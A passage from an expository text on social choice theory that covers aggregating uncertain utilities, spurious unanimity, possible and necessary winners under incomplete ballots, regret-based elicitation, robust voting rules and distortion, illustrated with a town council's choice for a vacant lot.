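The Pareto theorem deals with one profile at a time, so it allows the council to give Ana most of the weight in one decision and Ben most of it in the next. For people with known utility functions, Philippe Mongin showed in 1994 that adding independence of irrelevant alternatives forces the weights to be the same in every profile. Here, the condition means that society's ranking of two options depends only on the utilities people assign to those two, whereas in Arrow's version it depends only on how people rank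 them.

With utility sets, the same approach fails. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, considers rules that take one utility set for each person and return a social ranking, and he proves that no such rule can satisfy all five of these conditions:

- Pareto indifference: if everyone is indifferent between two options under every function she might have, society is indifferent too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: society's ranking of two options depends only on the pairs of utilities that people might assign to them.
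- Completeness: society ranks every pair of options.
- Independence: mixing two options in the same proportions with a third never changes their ranking.
- Non-triviality: society is not always indifferent between everything.

The proof first limits the information a rule can use. Pareto indifference and independence of irrelevant alternatives together require the rule to ignore the options' names and use only the numbers. Independence then restricts it to the differences between those numbers. When the rule compares Park with Housing, it can use only Ana's difference of 10, Ben's of −7, and Carla's, which is anywhere from −8 to 8.

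Suppose we widen each range until it is symmetric around zero, so that Ana's runs from −10 to 10, Ben's from −7 to 7 and Carla's, as before, from −8 to 8. Swapping Park and Housing leaves this wider profile unchanged, so the rule cannot favour either. Since it must rank them, it must rank them as equally good. Independence also implies that a ranking which holds for wide ranges holds for narrower ranges inside them, so Park and Housing are also tied under the original ranges. The same argument applies to any two options in any profile, so society is indifferent between all options, which violates non-triviality.

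An example with one person shows how the narrowing step works. Suppose she has three possible utility functions. Under these functions, her utility for x exceeds her utility for z by 1, −1 and 1 respectively, and her utility for z exceeds her utility for y by 1, 1 and −1. With mixtures of the functions included, both differences range from −1 to 1, so society must treat x and z as equally good, and z and y as equally good, and therefore x and y as well. But her utility for x exceeds her utility for y by 2, 0 and 0, so society is indifferent between x and y even though x might be better for her and can't be worse.

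We can next chain two comparisons of this new kind, so that the difference in one is 2 exactly when the difference in the other is 0. The total difference is then always 2, so she definitely prefers the first option to the last, but society is still indifferent. This happens because comparing options two at a time loses the information about which utilities can occur together.

The theorem covers only rules that use the utility sets alone, so it doesn't apply to a council that also uses a probability for Carla's taste, which the sets don't contain. Such a council can rank every pair of options by expected total and still respect independence.

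The council could also pick one function from each person's set and add them up, but this violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. For example, suppose it considers only Carla and represents her by the average of the corners of her set, which gives Park and Housing 5 each. It then realises that, if she likes housing, Mixed might be worth anything from 0 to 8 to her. Her set becomes a triangle with corners (9, 4, 1), (1, 0, 9) and (1, 8, 9). The average is now about 3.7 for Park and 6.3 for Housing, so Housing beats Park instead of tying with it, even though only the possible values of Mixed have changed.

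Independence of irrelevant alternatives is arguably too strict. Relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up, also violates it, because a third option can change a person's scale, as the car park changed Ben's. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gives axioms for this rule and lets social preferences depend on the menu. Danan therefore tries a much weaker version of the axiom, which applies only when just one person has any preferences. Relative utilitarianism satisfies this version, but the impossibility remains if Pareto indifference is made slightly stronger.

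### Staying silent or giving up independence

Danan's ways out still use weighted sums. If the council gives up completeness, it can choose a set Θ of acceptable weights and rank one option at least as high as another only when every sum agrees:

x ≿ y if and only if Σθᵢuᵢ(x) ≥ Σθᵢuᵢ(y) for every θ in Θ and every uᵢ in Uᵢ.

Once the council adopts the full Pareto principle and a continuity condition, only rules of this kind satisfy the other axioms. These rules use every combination of individual functions, so requiring consistency across profiles also prevents the council from discarding plausible tastes.

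With equal weights, the rule can't rank Park, Mixed or Housing against one another, but it can rank some lotteries. Any lottery between Park and Housing with a 36.4% to 80% chance of Park is at least as good as Mixed, because its total is at least 15 under either of Carla's tastes. The residents' own agreement settled only lotteries with a 60% to 62.5% chance of Park. The wider range shrinks as the council accepts more sets of weights, and if it accepts all of them, only the rankings that the residents themselves agree on remain.

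A council that has to decide every case can keep completeness and weaken independence. Danan's axioms then lead to the score

V(x) = minimum over θ in Θ of [θ₁ min u₁(x) + … + θₙ min uₙ(x)],

where each inner minimum runs over one person's utility set. With equal weights, this compares lowest possible totals, and with every set of weights allowed, it looks at the worst-off person under either of Carla's tastes. Mixed wins both ways, as it did under the maximin rules.

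These axioms keep independence only for mixing with egalitarian options, which give everyone the same utility for certain. They also require a half-and-half mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either. Suppose everyone rates leaving the lot alone at 2. A half-and-half mixture with this option lowers Park's lowest total from 14 to 10 and Mixed's from 15 to 10.5, so Mixed stays ahead. Mixing with Housing instead gives 16.5 for Park and 13 for Mixed, so Park overtakes Mixed. Park and Housing offset each other's risks because one of them suits Carla whichever taste she has.

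This can lead the council to abandon its own plans. Suppose it tosses a coin, builds the flats on tails, and chooses between Park and Mixed on heads. Before the toss, planning to build Park on heads guarantees an expected total of 16.5, while planning to build Mixed guarantees 13. After the coin lands heads, Park guarantees only 14 and Mixed guarantees 15, so the council changes its mind although it has learned nothing about Carla. This is the strongest reason to keep independence, but a council that keeps it may have no answer when the budget is due.

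Danan also combines the two approaches in stages. The council first uses the unanimous ranking, which is coherent but often leaves two options unranked. In those cases it uses a complete ranking, which must never contradict the unanimous one. Under a default rule, if the unanimous ranking doesn't place an option at least as high as an egalitarian one, the complete ranking must place the egalitarian option at least as high as the other. Together with the remaining axioms, these two requirements again imply the worst-case score, with the same set of weights in both stages.

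Much of the caution comes from the default rule. Suppose everyone would certainly rate a plain playing field at 4.8, for a total of 14.4. Park's total is 14 or 22, so the unanimous ranking doesn't place either option above the other, and the default rule selects the field. The council would pass up a possible gain of 7.6 points to avoid a possible loss of 0.4.

A weaker connection between the stages avoids this. It requires the complete ranking to favour x over y only if x does at least as well as y in comparisons with every egalitarian option. The score then becomes

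V(x) = a × (lowest weighted sum) + (1 − a) × (highest weighted sum),

where a is a number from 0 to 1. With equal weights, this is Hurwicz's formula for the town's totals, so Park wins if a is below 7/8 and Mixed wins if it is above. If the council is willing to accept any weights, Park scores 10 − 9a, Mixed 6 − 2a and Housing 10 − 10a. Mixed then overtakes Park at a = 4/7, so uncertainty about whose interests count more makes the compromise win at a lower level of caution. The axioms imply that there is a single value of a, but the council has to choose it.

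### When people also disagree about facts

Agreement can be misleading when people are uncertain about what will happen as well as about what they want. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes two politicians, Ann and Bob, who are considering a reform. Keeping the status quo gives each of them a utility of 0. The result of the reform depends on which of two international situations, A or B, occurs. In A, Ann gets 30 and Bob gets −70. In B, these utilities are reversed.

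Suppose that Ann gives A a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.2. Each of them expects

0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10

from the reform, so both support it. Yet their total is −40 whatever happens. They agree only because they disagree twice, about what they want and about what is likely, and the two disagreements cancel out. Economists call this spurious unanimity. It is why the Pareto principle causes so much trouble when people differ in both tastes and beliefs.

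Some unanimous preferences are more robust. In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) give each person one utility function and a set of probabilities she considers plausible. She unambiguously prefers one policy to another if its expected utility is higher under all of them. If society respects unanimous preferences of this kind, its utility function is still a weighted sum of individual utilities, but it can hold only beliefs that everyone with a positive weight considers plausible.

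Their example concerns European climate policy. Under a given policy, the French government thinks the chance of 4°C of warming is between 10% and 50%, and the British government thinks it is between 40% and 60%. The European Commission must then use probabilities between 40% and 50%. If the French range were 10% to 30%, the two ranges would not overlap, and the Commission would have to give one of the governments no weight.

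Beliefs are more restrictive than tastes because society's weight on an outcome in a given state of the world is a probability multiplied by a utility. A sum of utility functions is another utility function, but a sum of these products usually isn't a single probability multiplied by a single utility. For each state s and any two outcomes x and y, the Pareto principle implies

p₀(s)[u₀(x) − u₀(y)] = Σθᵢpᵢ(s)[uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)],

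where pᵢ is one of person i's plausible beliefs and p₀ is one of society's. The theorem assumes that for each person there are two outcomes about which only she cares. For such a pair, everyone else's terms vanish from the sum, and society's difference in utility is θᵢ times hers. If her weight is positive, p₀(s) must equal pᵢ(s).

People therefore gain influence by being certain. If the British government insisted that the chance was exactly 45%, the Commission would have to adopt 45% or ignore Britain's interests. Each government would then have a reason to claim more precision than it has.

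The dual principle works much less well for beliefs than for tastes, as Kurata and Nakamura show by giving Ann and Bob the same range of probabilities for A, from 0.2 to 0.8. Each politician now expects between −50 and 10 from the reform. Neither finds the status quo at least as good as the reform, because the reform is better for each of them under some probability in that range. Under Pareto*, society therefore cannot find the status quo at least as good either, although the reform lowers the total by 40 in every case. Kurata and Nakamura prove that under Pareto* several people can have positive weight only if they all share one exact probability, and that otherwise only one person's tastes count.

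Something similar can happen with tastes. The council knows that one of the two neighbours is a footballer who rates a pitch at 8 and the other is a noise-hater who rates it at 2, but it can't tell which is which. Suppose both would rate a flower bed at 3. Going by each neighbour's utility set separately, the council can't say that either finds the pitch at least as good as the flower bed, so Pareto* forbids it to rank the pitch at least as high. Yet the pitch totals 10 in both possible cases, and the flower bed only 6. Pareto* requires the council to allow for every combination of tastes, including two noise-haters, so it suits a council only when people's tastes can vary independently.

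For beliefs, one remedy is to apply the principles only to policies whose possible outcomes everyone values in the same way, which excludes Ann and Bob's reform. Danan and colleagues find that if the ordinary Pareto principle is restricted in this way, society may use any weighted average of beliefs that people consider plausible. The Commission could then use probabilities from 10% to 60%, and would still have guidance if the French and British ranges didn't overlap.

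The dual principle, restricted in the same way, prevents society from picking only the convenient beliefs. Suppose Ann and Bob both get 30 in A and −70 in B, so the reform is worth having only if A has a probability of at least 0.7. Ann thinks the probability is between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob thinks it is between 0.2 and 0.3. The ordinary principle would let society adopt 0.8 alone and favour the reform. The restricted dual requires that, for every pairing of one of Ann's beliefs with one of Bob's, society's beliefs include some average of the two. Society must therefore include a belief between 0.3 and 0.6. The reform is worse than the status quo under that belief, so society can't find it at least as good. If everyone has the same set of beliefs, the two restricted principles together require society to adopt exactly that set.

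Other restrictions don't require people to have the same tastes. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler proposed respecting a unanimous preference only if everyone affected would also gain under a single shared probability. This excludes the original reform, because Ann gains only if A has a probability above 0.7 and Bob only if it is below 0.3. Gayer and co-authors require each person to gain under everyone else's beliefs too. Under Ann's estimate of 0.8, Bob's expected payoff is −50, so the reform also fails this test.

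One could instead keep the full Pareto principle and relax the rationality requirements on society. Yves Sprumont did this in 2019, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, while Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler; Brandl; and Dietrich weakened the Pareto principle. Relaxing rationality may not help much, since *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves that respecting every unanimous preference without ignoring anyone remains difficult even when society can respond flexibly to people's beliefs.

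Weakening the Pareto principle seems the better choice here, though a defender of the full principle can object that overruling two adults who both want the reform is paternalistic. That would be a good objection if Ann and Bob were making a private bet with their own money. It is weaker when a government carries out the reform, because everyone can see in advance that one of them will lose 70 so that the other can gain 30. However, weakening the principle requires more information. Ann and Bob would both vote for the reform whether their agreement was genuine or spurious, so the government would have to ask people what they expect to happen as well as what they want.

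## Voting when some rankings are unknown

The council could avoid arguments about common scales and welfare weights by holding a vote, since residents would only have to rank the candidates. But ballots can be incomplete too. Residents skip candidates they have never heard of, answer only some of the questions, or don't return the form. Voting rules usually require complete rankings, so the council has to decide how to handle the missing ones.

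### Possible and necessary winners

A partial vote records the comparisons a voter has made and anything that follows from them. A completion of a partial vote is a full ranking that agrees with it. If Ana has said only that she prefers Park to Housing, her partial vote has three completions, because Mixed can go above both, between them, or below both. A partial profile has one partial vote for each voter, and a completion of the profile completes every vote.

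Konczak and Lang (2005) introduced the concepts of possible and necessary winners for partial profiles, in which some of the voters' preferences are unknown. A possible winner wins in at least one completion of the profile, and a necessary winner wins in every completion. *Computing the Extremal Possible Ranks with Incomplete Preferences* (Imber and Kimelfeld, 2020) distinguishes two versions of each concept, depending on whether a tie for first place counts as winning.

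Suppose the town uses the Borda rule, with 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. Ana and Ben rank the options in opposite orders, so between them they give every option 2 points, and Carla's ballot decides the result:

| Borda score | Park | Mixed | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Carla likes parks | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| If Carla likes housing | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Park and Housing are possible winners, but Mixed isn't, and there is no necessary winner.

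The council gets this result only if it keeps Carla's two rankings as a list. If it recorded them as a partial vote instead, her ballot would be blank, and Mixed would also be a possible winner because one way of completing the ballot puts Mixed first.

### How hard it is to find them

Checking every completion quickly becomes impractical, since a single blank ballot with ten candidates has more than 3.6 million. Xia and Conitzer (2014), in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*, worked out which common rules allow a shortcut. Together with some earlier results, their findings are:

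| Rule | Who wins | Finding possible winners | Finding necessary winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | Easy | Easy |
| Veto | Fewest last places | Easy | Easy |
| Borda | Most points, evenly spaced by rank | Hard | Easy |
| k-approval (k at least 2) | Most places among voters' top k | Hard | Easy |
| Simpson | Most support in her worst head-to-head contest | Hard | Easy |
| Bucklin | First to be in the top places of over half the ballots, as the number of places counted grows | Hard | Easy |
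| Copeland | Most head-to-head wins | Hard | Hard |
| Ranked pairs | Top of a ranking built from head-to-head results, largest majorities first | Hard | Hard |
| Voting tree | Winner of a knockout tournament of head-to-head votes | Hard | Hard |
| Single transferable vote | Last one left after repeatedly dropping whoever has the fewest first places | Hard | Hard |
| Plurality with runoff | Majority winner between the two candidates with the most first places | Hard, or easy if ties count as wins | Easy, or hard if ties count as wins |

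Here "easy" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the election. The "hard" problems are NP-complete or coNP-complete. No known method solves every case of such a problem that quickly, and most computer scientists think none exists. Konczak and Lang had claimed that both problems were easy for all rules that award points by rank, but Xia and Conitzer found a subtle mistake in the proofs. They then gave a correct proof of the claim about necessary winners.

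The necessary-winner and possible-winner problems differ for Borda because of how many rivals we have to consider at once. To show that Park is not a necessary winner, we only need one completion in which some rival beats Park. We can look for it one ballot at a time, filling each gap in the way that most favours that rival over Park. But for Park to be a possible winner, it must score at least as high as every rival in the same completion, and moving one rival down a ballot moves another up.

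The possible-winner problem can be computationally hard even when each ballot lacks only a few comparisons. Dey and Misra (2016), in *On the Exact Amount of Missing Information that makes Finding Possible Winners Hard*, count the unknown comparisons on each ballot. For Borda, the problem is easy if each ballot lacks at most one comparison and hard if it can lack two. Two missing comparisons also make the problem hard for the Simpson and Bucklin rules, while k-approval becomes hard at four.

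These results matter less for most real elections than the table suggests, because they assume that the number of candidates can grow without limit. Xia and Conitzer report that if the number is fixed and every vote counts equally, both problems are easy under any rule whose winner is easy to compute. They are therefore easy for the town with its three options, but might be hard for a group choosing among hundreds of combinations of projects. A shareholders' meeting might also face difficulty, because with weighted votes the possible-winner problem is hard for Borda and several other rules even when there are few candidates. "Hard" describes the worst case, however, and an election can still be easy to decide if one candidate's lead is too large for the missing ballots to overturn.

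Officials can stop asking voters questions once they know that a candidate is a necessary winner. When this is hard to compute, they may ask more questions than they need to, but they won't elect the wrong person as a result. Possible winners are relevant to manipulation. If the only blank ballots belong to a group of friends, a candidate is a possible winner exactly when the friends can elect her by voting together. Computational difficulty may make this manipulation harder, though it gives little protection in a small election.

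If the council wants a shortlist instead of one winner, it needs to know how high or low each proposal might finish. Imber and Kimelfeld prove that finding a proposal's best or worst possible place is hard for every rule that awards points by rank, including plurality. But for the usual scoring rules, it is easy to check whether a proposal could fall out of the top three, or any other fixed number of top places.

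### Choosing a winner by regret

Identifying the possible and necessary winners often doesn't settle the decision, as with the vacant lot. *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols* (Lu and Boutilier, 2011) suggests applying minimax regret to the scores that a voting rule awards. An option's maximum regret is then the most its score could fall behind the winner's in any completion.

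Park will be 2 points behind the Borda winner if Carla turns out to like housing, and Housing will be 2 points behind if she likes parks. Mixed will be 1 point behind either way, so the council builds Mixed, even though it knows that Mixed is not the Borda winner. Lu and Boutilier give a similar example with a rule that gives one point to each of a voter's top two options, and they don't consider the outcome a problem. Anyone who insists on a possible winner can still use regret to choose among the possible winners.

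Mixed is a sensible choice if a Borda point measures something that residents care about. This may not hold, because a voting rule needs scores only to identify a winner, and other scores can identify the same winner. If we replaced the Borda scores with 1 for the Borda winner and 0 for everything else, the winner in each completion would stay the same, but all three options would have a maximum regret of 1, and Mixed would lose its advantage. Minimax regret selected Park when the council used the residents' original utilities, because those utilities reflect how much the residents like the compromise, while Borda scores always place it exactly halfway between the other two options.

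How the council records a voter's preferences matters here too. If it entered Carla's vote as blank, her ranking could have any option last and another first, so all three options would have a maximum regret of 2.

### Calculating regret and choosing questions

For rules such as Borda, nobody has to list the completions. Lu and Boutilier take each pair of options, a proposed winner a and a rival w, and find the largest lead that w could have over a. Since Borda scores are sums over ballots, so is this lead:

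PMR(a, w) = sum over voters of the largest possible [score of w − score of a] on that voter's ballot.

If a voter has said she prefers a to w, the worst case for a puts as few options as possible between them. Otherwise the worst case puts w above a, with as many options between them as her answers allow. In both cases the algorithm only has to count options. The maximum regret of a is the largest of its PMR values, or zero if they are all negative. With n voters and m options, the total work is proportional to nm³.

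Suppose the council has Ana's full ranking, knows only that Ben prefers Housing to Park, and has heard nothing from Carla. If the council proposes Park and the rival is Mixed, Ana's ballot puts Mixed 1 point behind. Ben and Carla could each rank Mixed first and Park last, which puts Mixed 2 points ahead on each of their ballots. The largest possible lead is therefore −1 + 2 + 2 = 3. The same calculation for every pair gives:

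| Proposed winner | Possible lead for Park | Possible lead for Mixed | Possible lead for Housing | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | – | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Mixed | 4 | – | 3 | 4 |
| Housing | 3 | 4 | – | 4 |

For now, the council would choose Park. To choose the next question, the method compares the current choice, Park, with the rival that could beat it by the most points, Mixed. It selects the voter and question that could reduce the rival's possible lead most if the answer favours the current choice. Asking either Ben or Carla to compare Park with Mixed could reduce the lead by 3 points. Suppose the council asks Carla, who likes parks, and she says Park. Park's maximum regret falls to 1, and Housing is now the rival that could beat it by the most. The council then asks Carla to compare Park with Housing. She says Park again, and the maximum regret falls to 0.

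The council can now stop, although three of the five comparisons missing at the start are still missing. No completion gives another option a higher score than Park, though Mixed would tie with it if Ben ranked Mixed first and Carla ranked it second. In general, an option has a maximum regret of 0 exactly when it is a necessary winner, counting ties as wins. Lu and Boutilier (2019) point out in *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice* that maximum regret is therefore hard to compute for Copeland, ranked pairs and voting trees.

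In theory, Borda can require voters to reveal nearly everything about their rankings. Lu and Boutilier tested how often this happens with two sets of real ones, 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and 3,662 ballots that ranked all twelve candidates in the Dublin North constituency in 2002. The ballots supplied the answers to the questions, each of which asked one voter to compare two options. The table shows how many questions per voter each method needed to find a certain Borda winner:

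| | Sushi | Dublin North |
|---|---|---|
| Regret-based questions | 11.82 | 18.57 |
| Random questions | 20.63 | 31.22 |
| Full ranking by an efficient sorting method | 25 | 33 |

The regret-based method took about 53% fewer questions than collecting full rankings for sushi and 44% fewer for Dublin North. Finding an approximate answer took far fewer questions still. In Dublin North, the method reduced the maximum regret to 18% of its initial value with 5.82 questions per voter, while asking random questions took 24.03. The savings shrank when Lu and Boutilier generated artificial rankings with less in common, and voters had to reveal nearly their entire rankings when these were almost random.

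The savings were smaller when voters named their next favourite instead of comparing two options. In Dublin North, the regret-based method needed 5.47 answers per voter to identify the winner with certainty, while asking everyone for a first choice, then a second, and so on, needed 6.91.

These figures probably overstate how well the method would work in a public election. Of the 43,942 voters in the full Dublin data, the experiment used only the one in twelve who had ranked every candidate, and these voters may be unusually well informed. Each question also depends on the previous answer, so at 18.57 questions per voter, these voters would have to answer about 68,000 questions in sequence. The computer takes only milliseconds to choose each question, but people take far longer to answer, so the method suits a small committee or an online service better than a constituency. Kalech and co-authors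 proposed a scheme with rounds in which everyone names their next favourite at the same time. This needs far fewer waits but generally asks for more information.

### Ballots that rank only a few candidates

Another way to reduce voters' effort is to ask each of them to rank only a few candidates. *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates* (Bentert and Skowron, 2019) compares asking voters to rank their few favourites with asking each voter to rank a small set of candidates drawn at random. It evaluates the results by an approximation ratio, which is the chosen candidate's score on the complete ballots divided by the highest score any candidate gets on those ballots.

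With favourites-only ballots, each candidate's lowest possible score comes from assuming that everyone who left her out ranks her last. Her highest possible score comes from assuming that they all rank her just below their listed favourites. The method with the best guarantee compares these numbers and picks either the candidate with the highest minimum or the one with the highest maximum. If voters list ℓ of m candidates, the guaranteed ratio for Borda is at least

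ℓ / (m + ℓ²/(m − 1)),

which is a little below ℓ/m. For k-approval, with k larger than ℓ, it is exactly ℓ/m. For the Simpson rule, no method that always makes the same choice from the same ballots can guarantee more than 1/(m − ℓ), and theirs guarantees at least 1/(m − ℓ/2).

If voters list 8 of 50 candidates, the guarantee is about 16% for Borda and about 2% for Simpson. Both are poor. By comparison, a candidate chosen at random has an average Borda score of at least half the winner's, because the average candidate gets half the maximum possible score. Lists of favourites can therefore leave out almost all the relevant information, but the guarantees don't measure how often this happens.

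The method with the best guarantee can also choose someone who can't win. Bentert and Skowron describe four voters who each have a different favourite and all rank the same fifth candidate second. The rule gives 3 points for first place, 1 for each of the next three places and 0 for last. The fifth candidate always gets 4 points, while each favourite gets between 3 and 6, depending on how the other voters rank them. The fifth candidate therefore has the best guaranteed ratio, 4/6, but like Mixed she never wins, because at least two of the favourites always beat her.

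Random sets work well for Borda, even if each voter compares only two candidates. A candidate's Borda score on a ballot is the number of rivals ranked below her, so it is proportional to her chance of beating a randomly chosen rival. The share of comparisons she wins is therefore an unbiased estimate of her score. But a precise estimate takes many voters, because each compares only two candidates. Bentert and Skowron say that with 21 candidates, about 72,000 voters are enough to estimate a winner's score to within 1% with 99.9% confidence, but this figure is too low. If the winner has half of the maximum score, as in their example, the estimate needs about 108,000 comparisons that include her, which takes more than a million voters.

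Choosing a good candidate requires much less precision. Bentert and Skowron simulated elections with 50 candidates and up to 1,000 voters, who ranked 2, 5 or 8 candidates each. Under the Borda rule, having voters rank random sets of candidates gave good results with a few hundred voters. Random sets did much better than lists of favourites when the rankings were strongly structured, for example when voters and candidates had positions on a line and voters preferred whoever was nearest. This is probably because a voter at one end lists only the candidates nearest her, so her ballot contains no information about how much she likes those in the centre. Lists of favourites did better when rankings had little structure.

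Under the Simpson rule, lists of favourites usually did better than random sets, but they sometimes failed badly when voters and candidates were on a line. Random sets were reliable only when about 1,000 voters each ranked eight candidates. An organiser who expects most voters to differ along a single dimension, such as left and right, therefore has good reason to prefer random sets under either rule.

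### Steering the result by choosing the questions

*Manipulative Elicitation* (Dey, 2017) shows how whoever decides which comparisons to collect can influence a choice based on regret, even if every voter answers honestly.

Suppose that Carla likes parks and the town uses plurality, so Park would beat Housing by two votes to one if all the rankings were known. A clerk who wants the flats asks Ben to compare Housing with each of the other options, and asks Ana and Carla nothing. Ben ranks Housing first, so it has one certain vote. At worst, another option gets the other two votes, so Housing's maximum regret is 1. Park and Mixed have no certain votes, and Housing might have all three, so each has a maximum regret of 3. The council builds the flats because Housing has the lowest maximum regret, although Ana and Carla both rank it last.

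Dey proves that for Borda, plurality and many other rules, a clerk who knows the full rankings can do this for any candidate whose true score is above the lowest the rule allows. Under Borda, one voter who doesn't rank the candidate last is enough. The clerk only has to collect the comparisons that the candidate wins, which takes no sophisticated computation.

Dey's remedy is to require a minimum number of voters to compare each pair of options. Finding a successful manipulation then becomes NP-complete for all the common rules he considers. The restriction is useful, but NP-completeness is a worst-case result, and a clerk in a small town can still find a manipulation by trying the possibilities.

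It would be safer to draw the questions at random or select them by a published, fixed procedure than to let the clerk choose them. Asking questions until the maximum regret reaches zero also removes the problem, apart from ties, because the chosen option then wins however the remaining gaps are filled in. In the example, asking Ana and Carla one more question each, about their first choice, would show that Park has two votes.

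### Choosing a rule before preferences are known

A new council may have to adopt a voting rule before it knows what it will vote on or what its members will prefer. In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025) study this choice for a series of yes-or-no decisions. They judge a rule by each person's responsiveness, the probability that the outcome agrees with her preference. Responsiveness depends on the probability distribution of people's preferences. The planner choosing the rule doesn't know the true distribution, but has a set P of possible distributions, which includes every mixture of its members.

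A rule is P-robust if, under every distribution in P, at least one person has a responsiveness above one half. If nobody's responsiveness were above one half under some distribution in P, reversing every decision the rule makes would leave nobody worse off under that distribution, because each person's responsiveness would become one minus its original value.

A voting rule can fail because the planner doesn't know who holds which preference. Suppose a proposal passes only if three people all support it, and the planner knows that exactly one of them will object. The objection blocks the proposal, so if she knew who the objector was, she would know that this person agrees with the outcome every time. But if each of the three is equally likely to be the objector, each agrees with the outcome only a third of the time, and the rule fails.

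Their theorem states that a rule is P-robust exactly when there are non-negative weights w₁ to wₙ, not all zero, such that

(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) > 1/2

under every distribution in P, where rᵢ is person i's responsiveness. One direction is immediate, since a weighted average can't exceed one half unless somebody's responsiveness does. For the other direction, take the case where P consists of finitely many distributions and their mixtures. Make a table with a row for each person and a column for each of those distributions, and enter the probability that the person agrees with the outcome minus the probability that she disagrees. A standard result about linear inequalities, which von Neumann and Morgenstern used to prove the minimax theorem, leaves two possibilities. Either some weights on the rows make every column's weighted sum positive, or some mixture of the columns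 leaves nobody with a positive entry. The second possibility means that the rule fails under that mixture, which belongs to P.

If the planner can't rule out any distribution, P includes the cases where a particular pattern of votes is certain. The theorem then requires the people who agree with the outcome to have more than half of the total weight in every pattern. The rule must therefore be a weighted majority rule without ties, in which each person has a fixed weight and the side with more weight wins. With an odd number of voters, simple majority is the only such rule that treats everyone alike. With an even number, no rule can do so and meet the theorem's requirement unless it uses chance, but simple majority with a casting vote for the chair meets the requirement.

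A supermajority rule can produce an outcome that most voters disagree with. Under a two-thirds rule with nine voters, a proposal needs six votes to pass. If exactly five vote yes, it fails, and only four voters agree with the outcome. In every other case, at least five agree. If P treats all voters alike, the rule is P-robust exactly when the average number who agree is above 4.5 under every distribution in P. This holds whenever the probability of exactly five yes votes is below one half under every distribution in P.

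Suppose instead that exactly five of the nine people vote yes with probability 0.6 and exactly four do with probability 0.4, with all groups of the same size equally likely to be the yes voters. The outcome is no in both cases, so on average 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4 people agree with it, and each person agrees about 49% of the time. Reversing every decision would raise this to 51%.

The two-thirds rule passes the test but can still be worse for everyone than simple majority. The two rules give different outcomes only when exactly five people vote yes, and then simple majority satisfies five people while the two-thirds rule satisfies four. So if the distribution treats everyone alike and this case can occur, everyone has a higher responsiveness under simple majority. But Nakada and colleagues show that when the planner can't rule out any distribution, passing the test guarantees that a rule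 is efficient, meaning that no other rule, even one that uses chance, is at least as good for everyone.

The test assumes that everyone judges the rule by the same distribution. Otherwise, supporters and opponents of a proposal might all favor the two-thirds rule because each side expects more than two-thirds of the votes, which would be another case of spurious unanimity. If each person could have her own distribution, only a dictatorship would pass the test.

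A dictatorship also passes when everyone shares the same distribution, since it is a weighted majority rule in which one person has all the weight. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for rejecting rules. It may protect a different person under each distribution, and it doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Suppose the town chooses between Park and Housing by simple majority. Ana and Ben always disagree, so Carla is always on the winning side. The rule passes however she votes, but if she wants housing every time the question comes up, Ana never gets what she wants.

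## Voting when the strength of preferences is unknown

A council can have a complete ranking from every resident and still not know how much any of them cares. Suppose 100 residents vote on two options. Fifty-one slightly prefer A, 49 care only about B, and majority rule chooses A. If each resident's utilities sum to 1, the 51 give about 0.5 to each option, while the 49 give 1 to B and 0 to A. The totals are

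A: 51 × 0.5 + 49 × 0 = 25.5

B: 51 × 0.5 + 49 × 1 = 74.5

B's total is about 2.9 times A's, but the council would have received the same ballots if everybody had felt equally strongly.

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, introduced a measure of this loss. The distortion of a voting rule is

max over utility profiles of (highest total of any option) / (total of the chosen option),

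where the rule makes its choice from the rankings alone. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always finds the option with the highest total. One can also compute the ratio for a particular set of ballots, by considering only the profiles that fit them.

With the 51–49 ballots, choosing B would be slightly riskier than choosing A. If A's supporters were the only ones who cared, the totals would be 75.5 for A and 24.5 for B, a factor of 3.1. In general, if the winner of a two-way vote has a share v of the votes, the worst factor for choosing the winner is (2 − v)/v. This is 3 for an even split and about 1.2 when the winner has 90%.

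### Utilities that sum to one

With more options, the worst profile is less obvious. In *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) proved that we only have to search simple profiles, in which each voter likes her top few options equally and gives the rest nothing. Every other row of utilities is a weighted average of such rows. For example, Carla's park-loving row, scaled to sum to 1, is 9/14, 4/14 and 1/14, which is 5/14 of "only Park", 6/14 of "Park and Mixed equally" and 3/14 of "all three equally". To test whether a rival's total exceeds d times the chosen option's total, we add up one linear expression per voter, and the value of a linear expression at a weighted average of rows can't exceed its highest value among those rows.

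Suppose the council knows that Carla ranks Park first, Mixed second and Housing last, as Ana does, and that Ben has the reverse ranking. The worst cases are:

| Choice | Worst profile | Total of the choice | Best total | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | Ana and Carla like all three equally, Ben wants only Housing | 2/3 | 5/3 (Housing) | 2.5 |
| Mixed | Everyone wants only her or his favourite | 0 | 2 (Park) | Unlimited |
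| Housing | Ana and Carla want only Park, Ben likes all three equally | 1/3 | 7/3 (Park) | 7 |

An option that nobody ranks first may be worth nothing to anyone. The Borda rule can elect such an option, so its distortion is unlimited. Plurality cannot elect one, which is enough to bound its distortion. With n voters and m options, at least n/m voters rank the plurality winner first, and each of them values it at 1/m or more. Its total value is therefore at least n/m². No option's total can exceed n, so plurality's distortion is at most m².

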